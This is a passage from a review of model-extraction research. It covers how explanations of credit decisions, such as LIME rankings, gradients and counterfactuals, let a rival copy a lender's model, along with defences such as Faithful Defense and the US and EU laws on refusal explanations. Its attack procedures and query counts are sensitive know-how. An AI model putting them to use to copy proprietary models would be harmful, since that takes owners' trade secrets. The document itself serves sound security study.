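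The copier needs surprisingly little data for this. On the crop data, edges estimated from one example per class, 17 rows in total, improved the copy of a logistic regression by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. The handwritten digits, which have 16 features and ten classes, were harder:

| Source of the bin edges | Gain in copying the digits regression |
|---|---|
| 10 examples (one per class) | 12.9 points |
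| 20 examples | 15.4 points |
| 50 examples | 16.6 points |
| All of the copier's data | 20.1 points |
| The service | 18.6 points |

LIME also has a setting that uses labels. It fits a small decision tree to each feature and places the edges where the tree splits, so the edges could reveal something about how the classes differ. Magara and colleagues imitated these edges using the service's predictions on two examples per class, which the copier had already collected to start the attack. In seven combinations where such edges helped, results ranged from 2.7 points better with the copier's edges to 3.7 points better with the service's, and neither was consistently better.

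The copier's own estimates work less well when whole classes are missing from its data. When the copier had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges did better than the copier's in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. Even then, the copier's own edges added about 20 points compared with using none. The missing examples did more harm by depriving the copier of starting points in large parts of the input space than by making its edges worse. Copies lost 20.2 points when only the starting points were removed, and 1.3 when only the edges were degraded.

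A loan model has two classes, so a rival lender will almost certainly have examples of both. But the rival's customers may differ from the bank's, and these experiments do not show how well an attack would work with data from a very different population.

### Copying without any explanations

Cutpurse, the attack that Magara and colleagues built from these findings, uses the service's predictions and never requests an explanation. The copier first computes quartiles from their own data. Then they mix or alter their examples to create a few new inputs that are realistic but as different as possible from those already collected. Next they take pairs of examples that got different decisions and repeatedly halve the gap between them, which produces queries close to where the decision changes. They use the remaining queries to test small changes around their own bin edges, choosing the features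 at random.

The mixing and halving are old techniques, and the halving is much the same as the search that finds the thresholds of the loan tree. Magara and colleagues compared Cutpurse with four simpler attackers that had the same query budget:

| Attacker | Explanations used | Average fidelity, 30 models | Tree, crop data | Nearest neighbours, nursery data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, steps from current value | None | 68.8% | 40.0% | 69.0% |
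| Autolycus without bin edges | LIME ranking | 69.6% | 39.7% | 80.5% |
| Autolycus | LIME ranking and bin edges | 76.3% | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| Random features, own bin edges | None | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| Cutpurse | None | 80.1% | 89.9% | 71.0% |

The comparison between the third and fourth attackers is the most informative. The fourth follows the same procedure as Autolycus without either part of the explanation, and on average it does just as well. The crop tree also shows that withholding the bin edges can mislead an owner into thinking the model is safe. Autolycus would drop from 78% to 40%, but a copier who computed quartiles themselves would still reach 78%, and Cutpurse would reach 90%.

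Across the four datasets with numeric features, Cutpurse beat Autolycus by 7 points when Autolycus had the bin edges and by 16 when Autolycus did not. On the other two datasets, nursery and mushroom, Cutpurse did 2.5 points worse than the full Autolycus. Every feature in those two is a category, such as a mushroom's smell or colour. The software codes the categories as arbitrary numbers, so their quartiles are meaningless.

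Categorical data also provides the best evidence that feature-importance explanations help an attacker. On the mushroom data, an attacker with the LIME ranking but no bin edges copied the random forest with 82% fidelity, compared with 67% for the simplest attacker. The ranking gave a similar advantage against the nearest-neighbour model in the table. An owner whose model relies mostly on categories therefore has some reason to worry about these explanations, even though they hardly change the average fidelity across all 30 models.

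Cutpurse also needs a reasonable number of queries. When limited to 100, it can use up to 55 on its first two stages, and it sometimes did worse than Autolycus, even when Autolycus had no bin edges. In the examples that Magara and colleagues describe, it had overtaken Autolycus both with and without bin edges by 250 queries.

### Comparing the same attacker with and without explanations

In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues propose a test that their own earlier attack had not met. To find out what an explanation leaks, one should compare an attacker who has it with the same attacker who does not:

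$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

Here *M* is a measure of success, such as fidelity, and *A* is the attacker's method. The attacker sees the prediction *o* and perhaps the explanation *e*, has background knowledge *K*, and can send *Q* queries. Everything except *e* has to stay the same, because if the attacker with explanations also has a better search procedure or more data, Δ includes those benefits too.

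Oksuz and colleagues find that many studies change several things at once, which can make their results misleading. In one study of membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, the new attack was much stronger than older ones. But a version that used no explanations was also much stronger, because part of the improvement came from a new way of querying the model.

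The review highlights DTMEA, an attack that copies image classifiers. Training copies to match both the predictions and the explanations, rather than the predictions alone, raised their accuracy by 1 to 2 points on two sets of simple greyscale images and by 7 to 10 points on two sets of colour photographs. MEGEX, an attack that uses gradients, has also been compared with a closely matched attack that doesn't use them.

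In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations make copying easier. They copied neural networks that classify molecules, using explanations that give every atom an importance score. They trained the copy to rank the atoms in the same order as the original did. They also created extra training examples by removing or rewiring unimportant atoms and assuming that the prediction would stay the same, which needed no extra queries. On one dataset, this raised fidelity by 3.4 to 11.6 points over training on predictions alone, depending on which explanation method the service used.

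When Ma and colleagues removed both uses of the explanations, performance fell to roughly that of the ordinary attack, so this comparison comes close to passing the test. It would be more convincing if they had also tried removing atoms at random, since extra training examples can help even when they are made without explanations. The advantage of using explanations was also less consistent for larger, pre-trained networks. On two of the three datasets in that experiment, at least one attack without explanations achieved higher fidelity than the attack that used them.

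These attacks train the copy to reproduce the explanation as well as the prediction, so it learns from every atom's score or every region of an image's importance map. Autolycus uses the scores only to pick three features. The results for molecules and photographs therefore don't contradict the results for tables, but they show that attributions aren't always harmless.

Magara and colleagues' comparisons pass the test for both the ranking and the bin edges, but the bin-edge result also shows a weakness in the test. Holding the attacker's method fixed gives Δ = 6.66 points, which looks like a leak only because the method, without bin edges, made poor use of data the attacker already had. An owner learns more by comparing the best attack with explanations to the best attack without them.

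### What an owner gains by withholding attributions

Even where attributions do help a copier, removing them from the service may not keep them out of the copier's hands. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways of obtaining an explanation:

1. The service returns it in answer to the attacker's own query.
2. The attacker computes it from the service's predictions, or from a copy of the model.
3. The attacker gets hold of an explanation that the service produced for someone else, for example because an applicant posted a refusal letter online.
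4. The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training process.
5. The owner publishes a simpler model that explains the whole system, and anyone can keep studying it.

Switching off the explanations closes the first route and eventually the third. The second stays open, but it can be expensive. If LIME tries 5,000 variations for each explanation, a copier who runs it on the bank's model has to pay for 5,000 predictions, whereas getting an explanation from the bank takes one query. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report the number of requests and, where possible, how many times the model ran to answer them.

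The experiments on tables do not rule out a leak through the exact values of the attributions. Magara and colleagues tested the order of the attributions but not other uses of these values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's weights for a linear function are proportional to the function's coefficients, and that features the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also show that an explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. With four bins for each of three features, the bank's LIME software can produce only 64 explanations, and a copier could collect them all given enough time.

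A service that returns decisions without probabilities, but also returns LIME weights calculated from those probabilities, could therefore reveal some of the information it meant to withhold. For a logistic regression, rounding the LIME weights or reporting only their order might be a sensible precaution, but it would make little difference if the service also returned precise probabilities.

Withholding LIME or SHAP attributions does little to protect a small model with mostly numeric features. Someone with a modest amount of similar data can copy the model about as well without them, and limiting queries or giving less precise probabilities would hinder copying more. Applicants like the 22-year-old would lose most, because they would no longer learn that their age and savings counted against them.

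## Do gradients and counterfactual explanations make copying easier?

Gradients and counterfactuals can help a copier much more than LIME or SHAP attributions do. A gradient can contain a model's weights, and a counterfactual shows where the model's decision changes. How much they help depends on the kind of model, and some black boxes are as easy to copy as a readable decision tree.

### What a gradient reveals

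A gradient shows how much a model's output changes in response to a small change in each input feature. In a linear model, this rate of change is constant and equals the feature's weight. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that a single gradient therefore reveals all the weights.

A logistic regression takes one more step, because its gradient is the weights *w* multiplied by a factor that depends on the probability *p*:

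$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,w$$

The credit score described earlier returned a probability of 0.119 for an application with zeros everywhere. The factor there is 0.119 × 0.881, or 0.1048, and the gradient for income is 0.0524. Dividing the gradient by the factor gives the income weight, 0.5. The weights on age and savings can be found the same way, and the probability gives the constant, so one query reveals what would otherwise take four.

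Gradients don't help anyone copy the loan tree. A small change that doesn't cross a threshold, such as raising the 22-year-old's savings from 3,000 to 3,010, leaves the decision the same. The gradient is therefore zero except at a threshold, where it doesn't exist. Gradient explanations suit models whose output changes smoothly, and they most often appear as heat maps over images.

Milli and colleagues also recover neural networks with one hidden layer. The gradient of such a network stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, and the copier exploits this in three steps:

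1. Take two points on a random line through the input space. If their gradients differ, at least one neuron switches between them.
2. Halve the gap until the points are so close that probably only one neuron switches. The difference between the two gradients is then that neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, though the sign is still unknown.
3. Continue along the line until every neuron has turned up, then use ordinary predictions to work out the signs.

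The number of queries needed to copy a network from its gradients grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of hidden neurons. With predictions alone, it must grow at least in proportion to *d* × *h*, where *d* is the number of inputs, because a prediction is one number and a gradient is *d* numbers. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, ignoring constant factors, that is a few hundred queries with gradients and 78,400 with predictions alone. The proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden neurons than inputs.

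In 2018, Milli and colleagues trained copies of other networks to match the originals' gradients as well as their predictions. Their copy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using predictions alone. With two larger networks for colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. These results measure the copies' accuracy, and they are better evidence of how much gradients help than of how hard it would be to copy a current model.

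MEGEX, a 2024 attack, is for copiers who have no suitable images and must generate their own inputs. They normally use most of their queries to estimate gradients, but MEGEX gets the gradients from the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that its copy of a photo classifier reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a matched attack without explanations took 20 million. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the queries would cost $1,250 instead of $10,000.

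Processing gradients before releasing them is an unreliable defence. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy versions of an image to produce a cleaner heat map, and Milli and colleagues found that it helped copiers practically as much as raw gradients did. MEGEX also worked with smoothed gradients on two image datasets but was less effective with them on a third. Withholding gradients gives less protection if the service returns precise probabilities, because a copier can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes about *d* extra queries per gradient.

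### What a counterfactual reveals

A single counterfactual is very useful to a copier, even though it discloses little about how a complicated model works. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they disclose so little. Finding the savings threshold in the loan tree by repeatedly halving the range takes about ten queries, but a refused applicant who is told "approved if savings were 5,000" learns it from one.

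The copier can also choose which threshold to learn. Suppose the bank returns the closest counterfactual, counting ten years of age as equal to 4,000 in savings, as before. The 22-year-old who earns 8,000 and has saved 3,000 learns that the bank would have approved them at 25. An 18-year-old with the same income and savings is further from 25, so the closest change is raising savings to 5,000. A 40-year-old who earns 3,000 learns that the income threshold is 5,000. These three queries reveal the three thresholds that took 27 queries to find by halving, although the copier can't yet be sure there are no others.

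An exact counterfactual shows that a particular input gets the other decision and that no closer input does. In the 22-year-old's case, no application less than three years' worth of change away from theirs would be approved. If the model is linear, these two facts together can be enough to reveal the whole rule.

### Linear models: sometimes a single answer

Suppose another bank approves anyone for whom twice their income plus their savings is at least 10,000. It refuses an applicant who earns 2,000 and has saved 1,000, and its refusal letter gives the closest application it would have approved. If the bank measures distance in a straight line, this counterfactual has an income of 4,000 and savings of 2,000. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the increases in income and savings, 2,000 and 1,000, have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the weights. Putting the counterfactual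 into the formula gives the cut-off, 2 × 4,000 + 2,000 = 10,000, so the applicant can work out the bank's entire rule from one refusal letter.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that this works for any number of features, provided that the distance measure is smooth. It fails if the bank measures distance by adding up the changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind. The closest approved application then changes only the income, to 4,500, which shows that income weighs at least as much as savings but not how much more. The copier therefore needs more points on the boundary, and Otto and colleagues show that *p* + 1 counterfactuals are normally enough for *p* features.

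| What the service returns | Queries to copy a linear model with 10 features |
|---|---|
| Decisions and closest counterfactuals, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Decisions and closest counterfactuals, changes added up | 11 |
| Exact probabilities, no explanations | 11 |

A bank that returns exact counterfactuals may therefore gain nothing by hiding its probabilities. A copy built from counterfactuals does not reproduce those probabilities, though, because doubling the weights and the cut-off changes the probabilities but leaves every decision the same.

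Some lenders might prefer robust counterfactuals, which lie some distance beyond the boundary so that they still lead to approval if the applicant's circumstances shift a little. Otto and colleagues find that these double the number of queries a copier needs, because the copier also needs an ordinary decision for each one. This result assumes the copier knows how far beyond the boundary the counterfactuals lie.

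The proofs also assume that features can take any value and that the bank always finds the closest counterfactual. Real forms have whole-number ages and yes-or-no boxes, and a sensible bank would not suggest changing an applicant's age. If explanations leave age out, the first one won't reveal its weight, but a second application with a different age would show how far the boundary moves. The exact query counts are therefore too low for real forms, though a few extra queries would probably make up much of the difference.

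### Rebuilding a tree or a forest

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method that copies trees exactly and lets the copier know when the copy is complete. The copier picks a box, meaning a range of values for each feature, and submits the application at its centre. The service returns the decision and a counterfactual from inside the box. The copier splits the box at the point where the decision changed and repeats the procedure on each part. If the service reports that a box contains no counterfactual, every application in that box gets the same decision.

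On the loan tree, with the same ranges as before, the attack runs as follows:

| Box | Decision at the centre | Closest opposite decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | Deny | Income 5,000 | Split on income |
| Income below 5,000 | Deny | None | Finished |
| Income 5,000 or more | Approve | Age 24 | Split on age |
| Income 5,000 or more, aged 25 or over | Approve | None | Finished |
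| Income 5,000 or more, under 25 | Deny | Savings 5,000 | Split on savings |
| The same, with savings below 5,000 | Deny | None | Finished |
| The same, with savings of 5,000 or more | Approve | None | Finished |

Seven queries are enough to determine the model's decision on all 80 million possible applications. The earlier copy, made from decisions alone, took about 35 queries and required assuming that each feature had only one threshold.

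The copier learns more from the answer "none" than from any of the thresholds. In the earlier example, the bank approves one oddly specific 43-year-old with a low income. A copier that sees only decisions would have to find that exception by luck. Here the copier asks about the box of low incomes, and the service has to return the 43-year-old.

The loan tree is an easy case. When the attack finds thresholds in an unhelpful order, it splits boxes that the original tree never split. If feature *i* has *s<sub>i</sub>* thresholds, the number of queries can reach

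$$2\prod_{i}(s_i+1)-1,$$

which is 15 for the loan tree but about two million for a tree with one threshold on each of 20 features. Khouna and colleagues prove that choosing a different point in each box would not improve this worst case.

Real trees were much easier to copy than that. On five datasets, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method, even though their method also used information about which leaf each input reached. The gap was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features.

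The attack also works on random forests, because a single tree can represent the combined vote of a forest's trees. On data about defendants in Florida, it exactly copied a forest of five trees and 487 nodes in 74 queries on average, and one of 100 trees and 6,855 nodes in 130. The data have only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so even a huge forest can't divide the defendants in very many ways. A forest that used 40 features might be much harder to copy.

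This attack needs a service that can search any box the copier names and is always right when it reports that the box contains no counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues used an optimisation solver that guarantees this, but a typical lender would return one or two suggestions and would not accept a box. Khouna and colleagues state in their conference slides that the attack also works with counterfactuals that are not the closest. The attack would still lose its guarantee if the search could miss a counterfactual, because the copier would mistake an unfinished box for a finished one.

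### Neural networks: close copies

Nobody has a comparable method for recovering ordinary neural networks exactly from counterfactuals, so copiers use the counterfactuals as extra training examples. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs were the first to try this, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020). They sent records to networks trained on three tabular datasets and trained copies on the decisions and counterfactuals returned. After 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on about 94% of test cases for census incomes, 93% for reoffending and 98% for credit-card defaults.

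The comparison with copying from decisions alone is less convincing. On the income data, the copy made without counterfactuals used 8,059 queries and reached only 81% agreement. Its accuracy was 76%, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody, so it had probably learned very little. On the reoffending data, trying other network layouts raised the agreement of the copy made without counterfactuals from 71% to 85%. Counterfactuals very likely helped, but a better-trained copy without them would have narrowed the gap.

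Copying also worked better when the copier knew how each feature was distributed in the population. On the income data, agreement after 1,000 queries was about 93% with that knowledge and about 85% when the copier submitted values at random. Returning several different counterfactuals per query gives applicants useful options, but it also increased agreement.

A copy trained on counterfactuals can put the decision threshold in the wrong place. The 18-year-old with savings of 3,000 would have got the loan with 5,000, and a copy trained on those two examples tends to put the threshold halfway between them, at 4,000. To correct this, *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) submits the counterfactual as a new application and asks for its counterfactual too. The bank would refuse the same applicant with savings of 4,990, so the copy now puts the threshold at 4,995, halfway between 4,990 and 5,000.

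For a linear model, Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to make an exact copy, even if the service's counterfactuals overshoot the boundary. For neural networks, they offer only experimental evidence. Across five datasets, their copies agreed with the originals more than copies made by other methods did when queries were few, but this advantage shrank as queries increased.

DualCF requires a service that also tells successful applicants what changes would have led to a refusal. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) develops an attack for the more likely case, in which a bank explains only its refusals. Explaining only refusals would not protect the linear rule above, because a single refusal letter was enough to reveal it.

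Deeper networks can be harder to imitate. In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues attacked networks with 16 hidden layers without knowing their layout or training data. After 1,000 queries with counterfactuals, the copies reached 80% agreement on house prices and 96% on brain recordings. When the researchers added heavy noise while training the counterfactual generator, agreement on house prices fell to 72%. The noise weakened the explanations far more. Following one now raised the model's confidence in the desired outcome by an average of 0.06, down from 0.49.

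### What secrecy a black box keeps

For models of tabular data, exact counterfactuals leak the most information. They can reveal linear models, trees and forests completely, whereas trees and forests have no useful gradients. Exact gradients are probably the greater danger for neural networks, but few lenders would give them to applicants, who couldn't do much with a list of sensitivities.

| Model | Copy from exact gradients | Copy from counterfactuals |
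|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Exact, from one query | Exact, from one query or slightly more than the number of features |
| Decision tree | Gradients don't help | Exact, if the service searches any box |
| Random forest | Gradients don't help | Exact, if the service searches any box |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Exact, under Milli and colleagues' assumptions | Approximate |
| Deeper neural network | Approximate, with far fewer queries than from predictions | Approximate |

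No one can follow the votes of 100 trees, but that does not protect a forest from being copied. A service that gives precise answers about where the votes change can reveal the result as fully as it would for a single tree. A forest with many features may take longer to copy because of its size, but a large single tree would have the same advantage.

A neural network keeps more of its protection when its owner returns counterfactuals, because there is no known way to use them to recover it exactly. A copy that agrees with the original on 94% of cases still gets the bank's decision wrong for 6 applicants in 100. Those errors could matter to someone who wants to predict the decision in a borderline case, but much less to a rival lender who only wants accuracy. In Aïvodji and colleagues' experiments, the copies roughly matched the originals' accuracy by 1,000 queries when the copier had realistic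 data.

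## Can a secret model give true reasons without being copied?

An owner can make each reason narrower than the rule behind it, so that a copier learns little more from the reasons than from the decisions. Zhong and colleagues' method, Faithful Defense, does this and worked fairly well in tests on credit data. But it can't protect a model that a copier could rebuild from decisions alone. The reasons it gives people also include conditions that made no difference to their decisions, which credit law may not allow.

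### Why true rules are valuable to a copier

The loan tree rejects 41.75 million of the 80 million possible applications, 40 million of them because of low income. If the bank quotes the exact rule in its refusal letters, one letter to a low earner reveals its decision on half of all possible applications. A second letter, to the 22-year-old, reveals the only other ground for refusal, although the copier would still have to check that there are no more.

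A LIME explanation can also look like a rule, for example "income between 2,000 and 6,000". But the ends of that range normally come from the bank's data, so the range can include people the bank approves. Zhong and colleagues measured how often this happens by treating LIME's explanations of refusals as rules. On credit data from FICO, 19.78% of the people the model approved matched at least one of these explanations. The rate was 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a small set of loan applications.

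For explanations that contained the model's real rules, the rate was necessarily zero on all three datasets, because anyone who meets a refusal rule is refused. LIME's explanations describe the model near one case and were not designed to predict decisions for other people. Their errors hinder a copier who tries to use them for that purpose. An owner who gives honest reasons for a readable model therefore takes a risk of being copied that the owner of a black box can avoid.

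### How Faithful Defense narrows a reason

Faithful Defense works on decision sets, which are lists of rules with one or more conditions each. The model refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. An owner can turn any decision tree into a decision set by writing out each path that ends in a refusal. An owner can also convert points scores that divide each feature into a few ranges, which Zhong and colleagues describe as the most common type of model in financial risk scoring.

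Under their definition, an explanation *E* is faithful if it includes all the conditions of a rule *R* that the applicant met:

$$R \subseteq E$$

The bank can add other conditions that are true of the applicant. Each one makes the explanation apply to fewer people or the same number. The bank adds at most *l* conditions to keep the letter short, and looks for the ones that make the explanation cover the fewest people in its records.

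Suppose the bank refuses a 40-year-old who earns 3,000, has saved 2,000 and rents a home. The rule is "income below 5,000", and the bank's records contain 100 people who meet it. The bank can add two conditions and is considering three:

- "Aged 35 or over" excludes 60 of the 100.
- "Savings of at least 1,000" excludes 45.
- "Rents a home" excludes a different 45.

The age condition excludes 30 of the people excluded by the savings condition and 30 of those excluded by the renting condition. The possible pairs therefore give these results:

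| Conditions added | People excluded | People still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Age and savings | 75 | 25 |
| Age and renting | 75 | 25 |
| Savings and renting | 90 | 10 |

The best letter gives the reason as "income below 5,000, savings of at least 1,000, and rents a home". A copier who reads it learns the decision for 10 of the 100 low earners instead of all of them.

Covering the fewest people is the same as excluding the most. Zhong and colleagues use this to show that the bank is solving a well-known problem called maximum coverage, which is to pick a limited number of groups, which may overlap, that together contain as many people as possible. Here, each group is the set of people one condition excludes. No known method solves every large case quickly, but standard optimisation software usually finds the best answer within seconds for problems of this size.

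A faster option is the greedy method, which always adds the condition that excludes the most people not yet excluded. In the example, it starts with age, because 60 is the largest number, and ends up excluding 75 people instead of 90. It can never do much worse than this. If the best *l* conditions exclude 90 people together, at least one of them must account for at least 1/*l* of whatever the greedy method still lacks. Each step therefore closes at least 1/*l* of the gap, and after *l* steps the greedy method has excluded at least this share of the best possible number:

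$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{l}\right)^l \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

For two conditions, the guaranteed share of exclusions is 75%, or 68 of the 90 people. But secrecy depends on how many people are still covered, and excluding 68 would leave 32, more than three times as many as the best letter covers.

The bank also keeps every explanation it has given and reuses an old one if it fits a new applicant. Otherwise, a copier could submit many nearly identical applications and get a differently padded explanation for each, with each explanation covering some new people.

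Reusing letters doesn't stop a copier from comparing those sent to very different applicants. Suppose a 23-year-old low earner receives the reason "income below 5,000, aged under 25, and no previous loan". This letter shares only the condition "income below 5,000" with the 40-year-old's. Every letter based on the same rule must contain the whole rule, so the copier can guess that the shared condition is the rule and test the guess on a few other low earners. Both letters include the exact threshold of 5,000 because Faithful Defense hides how many people a rule covers but not the figures in it.

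### Tests on credit data

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on the FICO data (10,459 people and 23 features), the German credit data (1,000 people and 20 features) and the loan applications (480 people and 11 features). For each dataset they trained a short set of rules to protect. The rules were 71% to 84% accurate, and at most two percentage points less accurate than a random forest or boosted trees.

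The copier could send 2,000 queries and knew how each feature was distributed, but not how the features were related. Zhong and colleagues tried three ways of choosing queries:

- Pick random applications that no earlier explanation covers.
- Use active learning to pick informative applications that no earlier explanation covers.
- Take an earlier application and move one feature just past the edge given in its explanation, starting with the features that explanations mention most often.

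After every 50 queries, the copier trained a new copy. The copy refused anyone who matched an explanation already collected and used a trained model, such as a small decision tree, to decide every other case.

With up to three added conditions, Faithful Defense's explanations covered fewer of the refused people than either the bare rules or rules padded with random conditions. This was true for all three datasets and all three ways of choosing queries. On the FICO and German data, copies also usually matched the original less closely after the same number of queries. Sometimes they matched it about as well as copies made without explanations, which is the best result this kind of defence can achieve.

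The advantage was less clear on the loan applications. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the method works better on larger datasets. The loan test set had only 96 people, so each disagreement changed the result by about one percentage point, and small differences would have been hard to detect.

When the copier moved features past the edges, Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model as well as LIME or better for the first 1,000 queries, and slightly worse after that. True explanations stay useful to the copier because it can add each one to the copy, whereas some of LIME's explanations would introduce errors.

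In these results, the explanations added little for the copiers tested, and a better copier might not need them. It could recover the whole loan tree in about 35 queries by repeatedly halving the gap between a refused application and an approved one, which none of the three strategies does. Faithful Defense can't make the loan tree harder to copy than that. It is more useful for models with many features and rules, where a copier who sees only the decisions learns slowly at first.

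### Is a padded reason misleading?

The 40-year-old's letter lists savings of at least 1,000 as part of the reason for the refusal. This makes no sense as an explanation, because no sensible bank holds savings against an applicant. The search for extra conditions ignores whether a condition counts for or against someone, and whether the model uses it at all. A reader might conclude that buying a home would help, when only a higher income would.

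Zhong and colleagues reply that the bank could have used a different model that makes exactly the same decisions. That model could replace "income below 5,000" with one rule for low earners who rent and have saved at least 1,000, and other rules for the remaining low earners. The padded letter would then quote one of the model's rules word for word.

The reply is logically sound, but it would justify almost any padding. A bank that recorded star signs could split one rule into twelve, one for each sign, and tell an applicant that they were refused for having a low income and being a Gemini. Most people who ask for a reason want to know what made the difference, and that is still the low income after the rule is split. Zhong and colleagues say they don't aim to tell people how to get a different decision, partly because this would reveal which features the model uses. Yet they also list improving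 one's situation among the benefits of their explanations, and padding makes that harder.

Padding does less damage when the applicant wants to know whether the bank has done something wrong. The bank can add harmless conditions but can't leave out an embarrassing one, so the 22-year-old's letter has to include "aged under 25". An applicant who meets two refusal rules has less protection, because the definition lets the bank choose which one to disclose.

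Zhong and colleagues would have the bank warn in its letter that there may be other reasons for the refusal. The bank could also warn that some of the listed conditions may not have mattered. This would reveal little to a competent copier, who would assume it anyway.

### What lenders have to disclose

Zhong and colleagues read the law as requiring completely faithful explanations that reveal the model's reasoning, but US credit law requires less. A lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding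 that the period was too short.

A US bank could therefore probably give "income" as its reason and keep the threshold of 5,000 secret. Copiers would learn from the letter only which feature mattered, much as they would from the top entry in a LIME or SHAP ranking. Such rankings gave copiers no advantage on average in Magara and colleagues' experiments. The conflict between honesty and secrecy is milder for a US lender than Zhong and colleagues suggest.

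Padding looks riskier under the same commentary. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system scored. The loan tree doesn't consider whether people rent, so the 40-year-old's padded letter would probably break this rule. The bank could limit its padding to features the model uses, but it would then have fewer conditions to choose from and would reveal which features those are. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, and a rule with three conditions and three additions would give six.

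These duties still apply, although the regulator has withdrawn guidance on them. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on how they apply to complex algorithms, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists it among the guidance that the agency withdrew in May 2025. The withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of the documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary (2025). The CFPB has since changed the underlying regulation, with effect from July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, not refusal letters.

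European law requires more. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but refused to say more, citing trade secrecy. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the company had given her false information, because the score she received suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

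The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company must do this even if its model is complicated. Providing the formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

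That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, so it carries the same risk to secrecy. Four possible letters to the 40-year-old show how the requirements conflict. The legal judgments are probable readings, since neither the commentary nor the Court addresses padding directly.

| Reason in the letter | What a copier learns | US refusal notice | GDPR explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Income" | One feature that matters | Probably enough | Probably too vague |
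| "Income below 5,000" | The decision for every low earner | Enough | Probably enough |
| "Income below 5,000, savings of at least 1,000, and rents a home" | The decision for a tenth of low earners in the records | Doubtful, because the model ignores renting | Doubtful, because it misstates which data mattered |
| "Approved if income were 5,000" | The income threshold | Probably enough | The kind of explanation the Court suggested |

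*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people who rely on an AI system's output. Anyone significantly affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to high-risk systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

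It is less clear when that right takes effect. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The amendment left other dates unchanged, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it seems to apply already. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in that part, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

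### Showing the model to an official instead

The Austrian case also offers a way to keep explanations honest without disclosing everything to the applicant. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

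An official who has the bank's whole tree can check whether "income below 5,000" was the real reason, while applicants, including any copier posing as one, receive only the short letter. Staff at data-protection authorities have a legal duty of secrecy, so showing them the tree is less risky for the bank than publishing it.

The arrangement depends on someone challenging the decision and on the official having the skill to test the model. The official also needs to know that the tree being examined is the one used to make the decision, which a zero-knowledge proof could establish.

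### Noise, query limits and watermarks

Other defences try to make the answers less useful or the copier easier to catch. Oksuz and colleagues stress that each protects something different.

The simplest defense is to add noise to the explanations, but it can do very little. In one attack on image classifiers that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Noise also makes the explanations untrue. A lender that randomly changes "income below 5,000" to "income below 5,400" is giving a false reason. Adding noise to the decisions instead would mean refusing some people who should get a loan.

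Differential privacy is a more careful use of noise, and its name can suggest more protection than a model owner gets. Take any two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one person's record. A process *A* that produces explanations is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

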